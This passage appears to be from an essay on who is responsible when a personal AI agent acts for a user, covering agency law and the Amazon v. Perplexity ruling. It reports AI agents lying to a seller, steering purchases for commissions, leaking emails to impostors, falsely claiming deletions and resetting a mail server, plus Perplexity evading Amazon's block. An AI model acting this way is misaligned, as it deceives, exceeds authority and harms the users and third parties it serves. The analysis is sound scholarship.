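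They plan to test this in an experiment where participants will discuss moral problems with a virtual character. Each participant's avatar will then repeat the participant's argument, improve it, or argue for the opposite conclusion, in either a clone of the participant's voice or a robotic voice. The most informative case for Dana will be the cloned voice arguing for something the participant rejects. If participants still feel like the author of the argument, sounding like someone can create a feeling of authorship without endorsement. That would make it even less useful to ask whether the accusation sounded like Dana.

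### The moral shield hypothesis

*The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous draft, argues that this feeling of authorship can be dangerous. In its hypothetical example, an investor has an AI agent that has learned from three years of her trades. The agent starts to exploit thinly traded securities in ways that harm less-informed investors. She can see the trades, but they look like her own competent strategy, so it doesn't occur to her to stop them.

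The usual worry about delegation is that people feel less involved and find it easier to excuse themselves. According to the draft, a well-personalized agent can have the opposite effect. The user still feels like the author, and because people rarely check actions that feel like their own, she is slower to notice harm. The draft has no experiments of its own, and it acknowledges that studies of delegation haven't varied deep personalization or measured the sense of agency. Other research covers only part of the argument:

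| Step in the hypothesis | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Personalization makes AI output feel more like the user's own | Some support for writing, from *Who Owns the Text?* |
| That feeling survives when the AI chooses and acts with little control from the user | Untested for personalized agents; Didion and colleagues found no immediate feeling of agency over the final result with an ordinary computer |
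| The feeling makes the user slower to notice harm | Untested |
| Users therefore let a personalized agent do harm for longer than a generic one | Untested |

The draft describes results that would count against it. Researchers could give some people a personalized agent and others a generic one, at several levels of automation. If personalization never affected the sense of agency, the proposed mechanism would be wrong. If users of personalized agents stepped in as soon as the harm began, there would be no shield. The draft also predicts that interrupting a user with warnings would reduce her sense of agency more than training the agent to avoid harm would. This prediction is also untested.

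Dana's week isn't the best example of the hypothesis. The draft predicts that the effect will be strongest when an AI suggests or drafts an action that the user can still reject, and weaker when the user sees only the result. A shield also can't explain why Dana failed to stop acts she didn't know about, though it could affect her afterwards, when she reviews what the agent has sent. The draft predicts that obvious harm will break through the shield, so she would probably still notice the false accusation. She is more likely to overlook the email to her colleague, because it sounds like her and agreeing to a deadline is ordinary for her.

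## Acting through a representative, in philosophy and in law

The tests of intention, endorsement and control all depend on something Dana herself contributed to an act. But people also act through others. If a lawyer with power of attorney signs the contract for a house sale, the owner has sold the house, even if the lawyer chose when to sign and the owner was asleep at the time. If Dana's AI agent acts for her in the same way, the plane ticket could be her purchase even though the software made all the choices and she knew nothing about it.

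### How one person's act can count as another's

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig calls this proxy agency. In *Proxy Agency in Collective Action* (2014), he asks how a group can announce something when only its spokesperson speaks. His answer relies on rules. Sliding a piece of carved wood across a board is a chess move only because the players are following the rules together. Similarly, a spokesperson's words are the group's announcement because the members have given someone that role and the audience accepts that words spoken in it come from the group. The members contribute by keeping up this arrangement, so the announcement expresses their agency as well as the spokesperson's.

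Ludwig writes about groups, but his idea also applies to a single person and helps explain why people can do only some things through others. In Davidson's example, Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, but Jones hasn't shot anyone. If Smith had instead bought Clifford's house for Jones, with Jones's authorisation, Jones would have bought a house. The rules that determine who counts as the buyer of a house allow the buyer to act through someone else. Promising and accepting terms depend on rules in the same way, so a proxy could in principle have done both for Dana.

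The old legal maxim *qui facit per alium facit per se* means that whoever acts through another acts himself. It doesn't explain when one person is acting through another. Taken literally, it would mean that Jones himself shot Clifford. The maxim is useful only together with rules about who has authorised whom to do what.

An extended agent is one actor with a device as part of her, while a proxy is a second actor who has judgment, can misread or refuse an instruction, and owes duties to the person represented. A proxy needn't be integrated with that person, since the house owner can appoint a lawyer she met that morning. Integration doesn't make someone a proxy either. A man may know his wife's passwords, write just as she does and predict her choices better than she can, but he still can't sell her car unless she lets him. If the software is part of Dana, its mistakes are hers, whereas a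 proxy's mistakes count as hers only if they fall within what she authorised.

Dana's email does not fit Ludwig's account easily. A spokesperson's audience knows it is listening to a spokesperson, but Dana's colleague thought Dana had written the email. A spokesperson also performs the role intentionally, and philosophers disagree about whether software intends anything.

### Actual and apparent authority

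In the United States, agency law comes mainly from state courts. The standard reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts often follow it but don't have to. Section 1.01 defines agency as the fiduciary relationship that arises when one person (the principal) shows that she wants another (the agent) to act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees. "Fiduciary" means that the agent has to put the principal's interests first.

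The rules are easier to follow if we first replace Dana's software with a human assistant. The assistant buys the same $600 non-refundable ticket to a conference after one of three instructions:

- The routine instruction is the one Dana gave her software, to take care of routine matters.
- The open instruction is to get her to the conference, with no mention of price.
- The capped instruction is to get her to the conference for no more than $400.

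Actual authority depends on what the principal has expressed to the legal agent. Under sections 2.01 and 2.02, the assistant has actual authority to buy the ticket if, at the time of the purchase, the assistant reasonably believes from what Dana has said or done that she wants it bought. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an employer who hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m., says it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, and picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably had authority to choose FedEx because the job was urgent and the employer hadn't specified a courier or a price.

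The open instruction works in the same way. If $600 is an ordinary fare for the trip, Dana has bought the ticket, even if she would have preferred a cheaper flight with a stop. Principals who give someone a lot of discretion are bound by reasonable uses of it, even if they regret giving it. The capped instruction gives no authority for this ticket, because nobody told to spend at most $400 could reasonably believe they could spend $600.

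The routine instruction is harder to apply. If Dana goes to a conference every month and has never objected to the assistant's bookings, a reasonable assistant might count this booking as routine. If she hardly ever travels, it would need a better reason to do so. Integration can therefore provide evidence, since two years of messages may show what Dana regards as routine. But even if the assistant accurately predicts what she wants, Dana must also have done something to show that it may act on that prediction.

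This test is stricter on Dana than the philosophical test of intention. It depends on what the assistant could reasonably believe, so she can be bound by a purchase she never intended.

Apparent authority protects third parties, who usually can't see a principal's private instructions. Under section 2.03, it exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes an employee with the title and business card of a vice president of operations. A seller can rely on these signs and hold the company to a large contract, even if the company never authorised it.

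Suppose Dana had told a travel agency that her assistant handled her trips. If the assistant then bought the ticket there, Dana would have to pay for it whichever of the three instructions she had given, unless the agency knew about the $400 limit. She could then claim the extra $200 from the assistant. Riedl and Desai apply the same reasoning to someone who is told to spend no more than $100, spends $150, and so owes the $50 difference.

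This doctrine doesn't fit a purchase on an airline's website well. The airline received Dana's login and card, so as far as it could tell, Dana was buying the ticket herself, and it had no belief about anyone else's authority. It knew who the principal was but didn't know that anything was acting for her. Agency law has detailed rules for the opposite case, in which a seller deals with a legal agent and doesn't know that there is a principal. Desai and Riedl explain that the seller can then hold the agent to the contract too.

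Section 2.05, on estoppel, comes closer, because it can make a person liable if she carelessly led a seller to believe that a transaction was on her account and the seller relied on that belief. Courts would have to decide whether giving software a password and a payment card is careless. That presumably depends on what the user knew about the product, and it would be harsh to call Dana careless for using it exactly as its provider recommended.

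### Ratification

Even if the assistant had no authority, Dana can accept the purchase afterwards. Under section 4.01, this is ratification, and it has the same effect as if she had authorised the purchase from the start. She can ratify in words or through conduct that implies acceptance, such as taking the flight. She must know the important facts and accept the whole deal, so she can't keep the ticket and refuse to pay the fare. If the routine instruction didn't cover the ticket, or if she had given the capped instruction, she could reject the purchase on Monday but would be bound by it on Friday if she had flown to the conference by then.

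Ratification gives Dana a buyer's rights and duties. The law can do this retrospectively because rules determine who counts as a buyer. But ratification doesn't make her the person who chose the ticket, just as approving of the finished email doesn't make her its author.

What Dana does after finding out therefore matters. Silence can amount to ratification if people would normally object in the circumstances, so she shouldn't wait a month before complaining to the airline. If she keeps the refund after learning how her agent obtained it, she may also be ratifying the false accusation against the seller, even though she might not think of this as accepting a lie.

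### Imputed knowledge

Section 5.03 treats a principal as knowing facts that her legal agent knows or has reason to know, if those facts are material to the agent's duties. There are exceptions, for instance when the agent is working against the principal. The rule stops people from avoiding inconvenient facts by sending someone else to hear them.

If the assistant read on the airline's page that the ticket was non-refundable, Dana couldn't claim to the airline that she hadn't known. This holds under both the open and the capped instructions, because the fare's conditions are material to the assistant's job of getting her to the conference. Under the routine instruction, it depends on whether booking travel was part of the assistant's job.

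It is unclear what counts as knowing for software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) observes that researchers still can't say reliably what an AI agent knows or whether it reports this accurately. The phrase "has reason to know" is also hard to apply. Dana's agent can search two years of her mail, which might include an old message warning that the conference could move online. A court might excuse a human assistant for forgetting that message. If courts expected software to find every relevant message, Dana would be responsible for knowing far more than a person could remember, although she would have received this message herself.

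In the false accusation, Dana knew that the goods were undamaged, but her agent made the statement. The English case of *Armstrong v Strain* (1952) was similar. An estate agent made an overly favourable statement about a bungalow without knowing about its defects, while the owner knew about the defects but not about the statement. The Court of Appeal refused to find fraud by combining the owner's knowledge with the agent's words. On that reasoning, Dana didn't lie to the marketplace, and the intention test gives the same result.

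### The duties of a legal agent

Authority rules can bind Dana to choices she didn't make. In return, a legal agent owes her duties. The duty of loyalty in section 8.01 requires the agent to act for her benefit in everything connected with the relationship. According to Kolt, this rules out profiting personally from her transactions, helping the other side, competing with her, and using her property or confidential information for anyone else. The duty of obedience in section 8.09 requires the agent to follow her lawful instructions and stay within actual authority. The agent must also act with care and competence and keep her informed.

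An assistant who bought the $600 ticket under the capped instruction broke the duty of obedience. Under the open instruction, the assistant obeyed but may still have been disloyal, for example by passing over a $540 seat on the same flight because the more expensive one earned a commission. Riedl and Desai describe a software version of this. A user wants something for less than $500, and an AI agent finds it for $425 and for $450. The agent buys at the higher price because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user pays a price she had accepted and may never learn about the cheaper offer, but a human agent who did this would break the duty of loyalty.

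Loyalty matters most under the routine instruction because that instruction specifies so little. The Restatement's commentary explains that without loyalty, principals would have to anticipate every way an agent might exploit a gap in their instructions. Dana can safely give a human assistant a vague instruction partly because the assistant isn't allowed to use the vagueness against her.

### English and Australian law

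English and Australian courts use a similar scheme, though they often call apparent authority "ostensible". *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) begins with a 1958 Australian case that describes agency as one person's authority or capacity to create legal relations between a principal and third parties. Ostensible authority requires the principal to have represented to the third party, by words or conduct, that the agent had authority. The paper proposes an official registry for AI agents, but leaves open whether a digital credential shown to the third party could be such a representation. The same question arises about Dana's login. If the login counts as a representation, an airline could hold her to the ticket much more easily.

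English law is stricter about ratification. In *Keighley, Maxsted & Co v Durant* (1901), a corn merchant bought wheat at a higher price than his principals had authorised. He intended to buy it jointly for them and himself but used only his own name. The principals approved the purchase the next day but later refused to take the wheat. The House of Lords held that they weren't bound, because the merchant had never told the seller he was acting for anyone else. The Restatement would allow ratification here. Dana's case differs because the ticket was bought in her name, so an English court would have to decide whether software that logs in as Dana is acting for her or posing as her.

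### Programs as instruments

The main obstacle to putting software in the assistant's place is that, according to a comment on section 1.04 of the Restatement, a program can be neither a principal nor an agent: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." The definition of agency also excludes software, since a legal agent must agree to act for the principal and software can't give legal assent. Software can't own property or be sued either, so if Dana's agent broke the $400 limit, she would have no assistant from whom to recover the other $200. The airline would also lose what Riedl and Desai call the warranty of authority, which would normally let it sue a person who claimed to act for Dana without authority.

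The instrumentality rule could bind Dana more often than agency law would, even though it denies the software any power to represent her. Under agency law, an assistant who exceeds actual authority may fail to bind her. Software treated as an instrument has no authority to exceed, so the $600 ticket would look like a mistake she made with her own equipment, as if she had typed the wrong date into the airline's form. People usually bear the cost of such mistakes unless the other side should have noticed them.

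Kolt describes the rule as the apparent consensus but points out that the Restatement gives little support for it. The comment cites one article, from 2000, and the words "at present" leave room for change. John Fischer had already disagreed in 1997, arguing that if someone uses a computer as they would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Matthew Scherer later noted that agency law already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes to depart from their instructions.

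On the other side, Anthony Bellia argued that the relationship between a person and a bot would not be recognisable as that of principal and agent. Shawn Bayern thinks that agency law would needlessly complicate how courts respond to unexpected behaviour by software. Some of the older support for the rule assumed that programs only do what they are programmed to do, which Kolt rightly rejects as out of date. Dana's agent, for example, chose an airline, a fare and wording for the seller without anyone specifying them. The better reason for the rule is that software can't answer for what it does, however much discretion it has.

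Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest, as a compromise, that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous. Simon Chesterman objects that agency law stops being useful exactly where that case is supposed to be strongest. When an agent goes beyond its actual and apparent authority, the principal isn't liable, and the law assumes that the agent can bear responsibility instead. The more clearly the software exceeded the cap in Dana's instruction, the stronger her reason for refusing to pay, and the more likely the airline is to be left with nobody to hold to the sale.

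### Using agency law without applying it

Kolt avoids this difficulty by using agency law to identify problems, without asking whether it formally applies. He considers AI agents actors, not mere tools. In one of his examples, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website from a $100,000 investment. The instruction leaves open which site to use, what to sell and how to treat customers, so the software has to interpret it, just as a human agent would. Users also know less than the agent about what it is doing, and their interests may conflict with those of the company that built it. The usual remedies may not help much, since bonuses and fines don't motivate software, and it can act faster than a person can supervise.

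Desai and Riedl argue more directly against applying agency law to software. They treat the law as a list of harms and ask how engineers could avoid them. Part of their answer is APIs, the interfaces programs use to make requests of one another. An airline's system can require identification and proof of payment, and a bank can decline a purchase that exceeds the customer's credit. If Dana wanted to enforce a $400 limit, a card that declined anything higher would work better than suing an assistant afterwards. When an AI agent buys the wrong thing, Desai and Riedl expect the bank can often reverse the charge.

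This solution works well for the capped instruction but less well for the other two. A payment system can check a price against a limit, but not whether Dana would regard this conference as routine. Reversing the charge returns her money but doesn't settle whether she was bound to buy the ticket. None of this helps with the email to her colleague, because no bank or airline checks whether she can meet a deadline.

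Riedl and Desai want developers to address such problems by training AI agents to be loyal and to disclose whom they act for. They say developers already train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but that this isn't enough. An AI agent can be helpful in the ordinary sense while favouring its provider's business partners. They point to OpenAI's rules from February 2025, under which a model puts instructions from the company deploying it ahead of the user's. This ranking has legitimate uses, including safety, but it makes undivided loyalty to the user impossible. A provider that profits from steering purchases also has little reason to train its agents not to steer them unless the law requires it or customers demand it.

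### The case that AI agents aren't ready

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, reject the analogy between AI agents and legal agents for three reasons. Agency law assumes a relationship between two people, whereas model trainers, hosting companies, app developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. They also argue that AI agents can't fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. Finally, the threat of liability deters human agents from misconduct because they have money, reputations and freedom to lose, and software has none of these.

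They support the second point with studies of how AI agents behave:

- On loyalty, Wu and others tested 23 language models as shopping advisers and found that most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Shapira and others reported that AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than the owner described the request as urgent.
- On obedience, which requires an agent to know whose instructions it is following, Shapira and others found that a false display name could be enough to obtain administrator access.
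- On disclosure, the same researchers described an AI agent that said it had deleted some names when it had removed them from only one of the places where it kept them.
- On care, another of their AI agents reset an entire mail server in order to delete a single email.

Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that these failures may look different within a year. Even if they persist, they don't show that an AI agent is the wrong kind of thing to represent someone, though they are a good reason not to trust it with a payment card. When an estate agent takes a secret commission or an assistant sends confidential files to the wrong person, courts find that they broke their duties, not that they were never agents. The points about divided control and deterrence are stronger because a more reliable model wouldn't remove either problem, and even a perfectly obedient program would have no money to compensate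 Dana.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous manuscript, shares much of its text with this paper, so it isn't independent support, but it adds a useful comparison of cases. If someone uses ChatGPT only to look up cheap flights, nobody has represented anyone. If a traveller books through an airline's own AI agent, the traveller is at most the third party, since the software works for the airline. If a programmer has the coding tool Cursor update a blog, there is again no agency relationship, according to the manuscript, because the tool works under the user's name and not its own. Dana's email is a lot like the blog update, so on this view her agent didn't represent her to her colleague, and the message was either her own or a mistake that went out under her name.

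### Authority without a responsible agent

Perhaps the law could keep its rules about authority without requiring that the agent owe duties. In a familiar precedent, a twelve-year-old whose parent sends her to buy milk on the family's account can bind the parent to pay, although she couldn't be held liable for a mistake as an adult employee could. Under the Restatement, people without full legal capacity can act as agents, but their own duties and liability depend on their capacity. Roman law provides a much uglier precedent. Enslaved people couldn't own property or be sued, but they ran shops and made contracts for which their owners were liable, within limits.

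These precedents suggest that the power to bind someone doesn't depend on being able to answer for misusing it. A court could ask what a reasonable human assistant with the same instructions and information would have believed Dana wanted, without having to find any belief in the software. Kolt reports a related proposal by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who would judge AI agents by objective standards and by intentions that the law ascribes to them. For Dana's ticket, the reasonable-assistant test would give the same results on actual authority as for a human assistant. The software would have authority under the open instruction but not under the capped one, and under the routine one the court would have to look closely at her past behaviour.

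So the analogy can help with attribution even if the software owes Dana nothing. It is harder to apply when the software exceeds the authority she gave it. The parent and the slave owner were available to pay when something went wrong, and the natural equivalent here is Dana. But if she has to pay for unauthorised acts too, the limits on authority no longer protect her. If she doesn't, the airline bears the loss from a purchase it couldn't have known was unauthorised. With a human assistant, whichever of them bore the loss could normally recover the money from the assistant.

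### The provider in the legal agent's place

The provider could be Dana's legal agent instead of the assistant. It is a company that can make agreements, be sued and pay damages, and it has more control than Dana over how the software behaves. *Agents Aren't Agents* considers this the only plausible way to fit AI agents into agency law. It rejects the idea that the software could be the provider's subagent, meaning someone a legal agent appoints to help with the principal's business. A subagent must be personally answerable to the principal and must put her interests above those of the agent who appointed it, and software does neither reliably.

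The results for Dana's ticket would be sensible. Under the capped instruction, the provider would owe her the extra $200 if she had to pay the airline. Under the open one, it would have to pass on any commission or get her consent to keep it. Under the routine one, it would have to act on a reasonable reading of what she had asked for. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang 2026) describes an American lawsuit that already rests on a similar idea. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued Workday, which supplied software for screening applicants, on the theory that the company was an agent of the employers that used the software. The alleged agent is the company, not its program, although the claim relies on anti-discrimination statutes rather than general agency law.

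The definition in section 1.01 still poses a problem because it requires the provider to agree to act on Dana's behalf and under her control. Her control is limited when the provider can replace the model overnight, and the provider may also refuse to agree. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that contracts can narrow fiduciary duties and that courts generally accept this if the principal consents, as users of large platforms tend to do without any real chance to negotiate. Legislators have restricted this practice in some occupations. In California, for example, talent agents need a licence and may not split their fees with employers. Most services that manage people's mail or shopping are not subject to comparable rules, so a provider could act as Dana's representative and use its terms to avoid most of the duties.

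Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, takes almost the opposite view of the provider's position. She calls developers "shadow principals" because they have a lasting but hidden influence over AI agents that are supposed to act for someone else. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises her argument that developers fall outside agency law's existing categories, which leaves courts without a clear basis for imposing some duties that would protect users and third parties. She wants to adapt those duties, including loyalty, rather than abandon agency law.

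Lee's description fits Dana's situation better in one respect. Her agent follows the provider's instructions as well as hers, so the provider looks like a second principal. But principals don't normally owe each other the loyalty that an agent owes them, so calling the provider a principal wouldn't by itself protect Dana. A new rule would have to give the provider a duty of loyalty to her. Calling the provider her legal agent would create that duty directly, but courts would have to find that the provider had agreed to a role that its contract may expressly reject.

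Cheong and colleagues suggest that providers could immediately start telling users plainly that an AI agent is not a fiduciary and owes them no duty of loyalty. This would at least be honest, and Dana could consider it before handing over her card. It would also make it harder for her to argue later that the provider had agreed to represent her, even if its advertising had promised her a chief of staff.

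## How courts have decided who acted

Courts have had to decide who acted when software used a website, even though lawyers still disagree about whether software can represent anyone. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a US appeals court held that when an AI agent shops on Amazon through a customer's account, it is the customer who enters Amazon's computers.

### The Comet assistant and Amazon's lawsuit

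The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer. Comet has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. If a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that only the browser exchanges data with Amazon's servers. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* reports that Amazon's expert conceded there were "no direct requests from Perplexity".

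Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store. Much of the dispute was about the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser's software to a website. Disclosing the AI agent there would have let Amazon block the Assistant, and Perplexity chose not to. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to Amazon's complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it. Amazon sued that November under a similar California law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute of 1986.

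Like OpenAI with its dots, Perplexity described its product in two ways. In public, it accused Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor, to have an assistant or an employee", as CX Dive reports. In court, it compared the Assistant to Safari filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

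On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. She found that the Assistant probably entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that the order never took effect because courts put it on hold during the appeal.

The appeal judges found the facts hard to classify. Judge Eric Tung suggested at the hearing that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

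### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, cancelled the injunction on 4 August. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court said that accessing a computer means entering it or a particular part of it. Amazon therefore had to show that Perplexity had probably entered its computers, directly or by using the Assistant.

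The Assistant itself couldn't be the one who entered. "Whoever" includes companies as well as individuals, but the panel called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it might be. The statute could apply to Perplexity, which is a company, but its servers had never contacted Amazon's, and the panel held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entering. The user was therefore the one who entered, "with the help of the Assistant".

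Calling the Assistant a tool doesn't settle whose tool it is. The same model of robot could be a burglar's tool for getting through a window or a householder's tool for fetching the post, depending on who is using it. The panel's argument depends on the program having run in a browser on the user's computer. That is a reasonable basis for deciding who entered a computer system, but a weaker one for deciding who was in control, because the panel also wrote that the Assistant "relies on direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

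The California law makes this problem more obvious, since it also covers people who cause a computer to be accessed. Sending instructions to the Assistant looks much like causing access. The panel agreed that this law defines access more broadly but still held that the user was the person accessing Amazon or causing the access, so the two claims "rise and fall together". That reasoning is a little hasty, because two people can both cause the same access.

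The panel also relied on lenity, the rule that courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the accused. The anti-hacking statute's wording is the same in criminal and civil cases, so lenity applied to Amazon's civil claim. If Perplexity were hacking Amazon, Perplexity's customers might be guilty of conspiring with it or helping it, and the panel thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted that. This is a good reason to read the statute narrowly, but it isn't evidence about who acted in the ordinary sense, and a court could accept it and still think that the user and Perplexity had shopped together.

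The panel's reasoning did not depend on how tightly the agent was integrated with its user. A user who had installed Comet that morning would be accessing Amazon just as much as one whose agent had two years of her messages. The panel also didn't ask who had chosen the product. In the case of Dana's plane ticket, its reasoning could show at most that she accessed the airline's website, not that she decided to fly.

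### What the ruling leaves open

The panel decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, and only on the facts presented so far. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (civil claims over wrongful harm). It also left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that amounted to entering Amazon's servers.

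According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. If Dana is the one who enters a shop's website, she also breaks its rule against AI agents. The shop could close her account and perhaps sue her for breach of contract, even if she never read the rule and didn't know her agent had visited the site. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could also bring computer-fraud claims against users.

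The panel's ruling makes users the ones who access the computer, even though the panel had worried about making them accomplices. Users still have a good defence under *Van Buren*, in which a police sergeant took a bribe to search a database he was entitled to use. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because the rule he broke concerned his purpose, not whether he could use the database. A customer who logs in to her own account with unwelcome software is in a similar position. The defence isn't certain to succeed, because the Court left open whether limits set only by contracts or policies can make access unauthorized.

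Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the panel had failed to defer to the lower court's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, according to MLex (2026). It also argued that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by AI agents. This argument is serious because a shop can see patterns across thousands of visits that no single customer sees. But it supports giving shops some way to exclude agents, not necessarily a criminal statute. The court refused to reconsider on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

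Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that data from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the lower court finds that the system worked differently from how the Ninth Circuit panel understood it, the August ruling may not protect Perplexity, because the panel limited its ruling to the facts before it.

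That same week, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Users saw a message saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to capture customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. Amazon's spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, which Amazon says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison treats Muse as a separate business dealing with Amazon, but the message relies on Amazon's contract with the customer.

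### Extension of the user or distinct accessor

*Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026), a commentary in the Harvard JOLT Digest, describes two ways courts can view an agent's provider in such cases. On the extension framing, the provider is like a customer's browser, which passes on her commands and shows her the results, so a court asks whether she was allowed to access the site. On the distinct-accessor framing, the provider is more like a friend she sends to the shop, who also needs permission to enter. Chesney used the distinct-accessor framing, and the Ninth Circuit the extension framing.

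A court can treat a provider as an "extension" of Dana, meaning that her permission covers the provider. It can do this without accepting extended cognition, the idea that things outside a person's head can be part of their mind.

The best precedent for the distinct-accessor framing is *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. With users' permission, it accessed their Facebook accounts and used them to promote itself to their friends. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its IP addresses, but Power switched to others. The court held that after Facebook objected, Power needed permission from both Facebook and the users. It compared the situation to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank can eject him even though his friend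 gave him permission to open the box.

Amazon relied on *Power Ventures*, which is clearly similar because Perplexity also had its users' permission and evaded a block. The panel replied that the earlier court had merely assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had spent most of its analysis on authorization. That is a fair description of the earlier opinion, but *Power Ventures* still applies to any provider that does count as accessing a website. The cases also differ in that Power was running its own advertising campaign, while Comet's Assistant was doing the customer's shopping.

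Both framings are harder to apply to an agent that runs on its provider's servers, as OpenAI's dots do. If Dana's agent works this way, the airline receives requests from the provider's computers, so the panel's main reason for saying that the user entered no longer applies. The extension framing might still apply, but it would need another justification. It would also be odd if moving the same program from Dana's laptop to a data centre changed who had entered the airline's website, even though her instruction, her login and the ticket stayed the same.

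The distinct-accessor framing avoids this oddity because the provider needs the airline's permission wherever the program runs. But any website could then turn an unwanted agent's visits into potential violations of the federal hacking statute by objecting to them. Wu points out that Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases on other retailers' websites. Under this rule, those retailers could use the statute against Amazon.

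A court can treat a customer as the one who acted even when the provider owns the machine. Cablevision, a cable television company, let customers use a remote control to record programmes on its servers. In a 2008 copyright case, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the customers made these copies, much as if they had used a recorder at home. The court distinguished asking an employee to make a copy from giving a command to a system that carries it out automatically.

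That contrast gives less support to the view that Dana's agent is her tool. Cablevision's customers picked the programme to be recorded, but Dana's agent picked the airline and flight itself, which is more like what an employee would do. The customer who presses the button also isn't always the only one who acts. In *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), Aereo streamed broadcast television to subscribers through small antennas at its own premises, and argued that the subscribers were the ones showing the programmes. The Supreme Court held that Aereo performed them too, largely because its service resembled cable television.

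Goldman compares *Perplexity* with *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case about RMG's software, which ticket brokers used to buy up popular tickets. As Goldman understands the murky facts, the brokers operated the software, but RMG helped by sending their requests through many internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several grounds. Goldman suggests that a provider may become the legally relevant actor if it does enough to help its users, although nobody can yet say how much is enough.

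### Whose errand the agent was running

Wu proposes that courts look at what the agent was doing and for whom, instead of where the program ran. If the agent was carrying out a task for its user, courts would presume that the provider shares the user's permission to enter the website. The website's owner could overcome this presumption by showing that a particular visit served the provider's own purposes.

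In agency law, the purpose of a task limits the agent's authority. In the English case *Joel v. Morison* (1834), the judge distinguished a servant driving on his master's business from one on "a frolic of his own", for whom the master wouldn't be liable. American courts have made similar distinctions for technology companies. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), a support company used automated tools to download Oracle's materials for Oracle's own customers, in a way that Oracle's terms prohibited. The Ninth Circuit held that this didn't violate California's computer-access law, because the downloading itself was generally permitted.

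The test gives sensible results for most server-run agents. If Dana's agent logs in to the airline and buys her a ticket, it is on her errand, whether it runs on her laptop or in a data centre. If the provider uses the same login to copy fares for a price-comparison business, the provider is on its own errand and needs the airline's permission. By this standard, Power's advertising campaign looks like Power's errand. Wu thinks nothing in the record shows Perplexity using customers' accounts for a project of its own. For Wu, evading Amazon's block doesn't change this, because the customers' logins were still valid and Amazon had objected only to their choice of software.

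Website owners may complain that they can't see what a user told her agent. Wu replies that they can examine the requests that reach their servers and get the rest through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence. But using discovery to find out why someone visited a website is expensive.

The test is harder to apply when a visit serves both the user and the provider, as when the agent buys Dana a more expensive seat to earn its provider a commission. Wu says a provider has left the errand when it does more than the user's "immediate command" requires. The agent had to enter the airline's website to buy any ticket there, so the visit itself is probably still part of the errand, even though steering Dana to the expensive seat would be disloyal.

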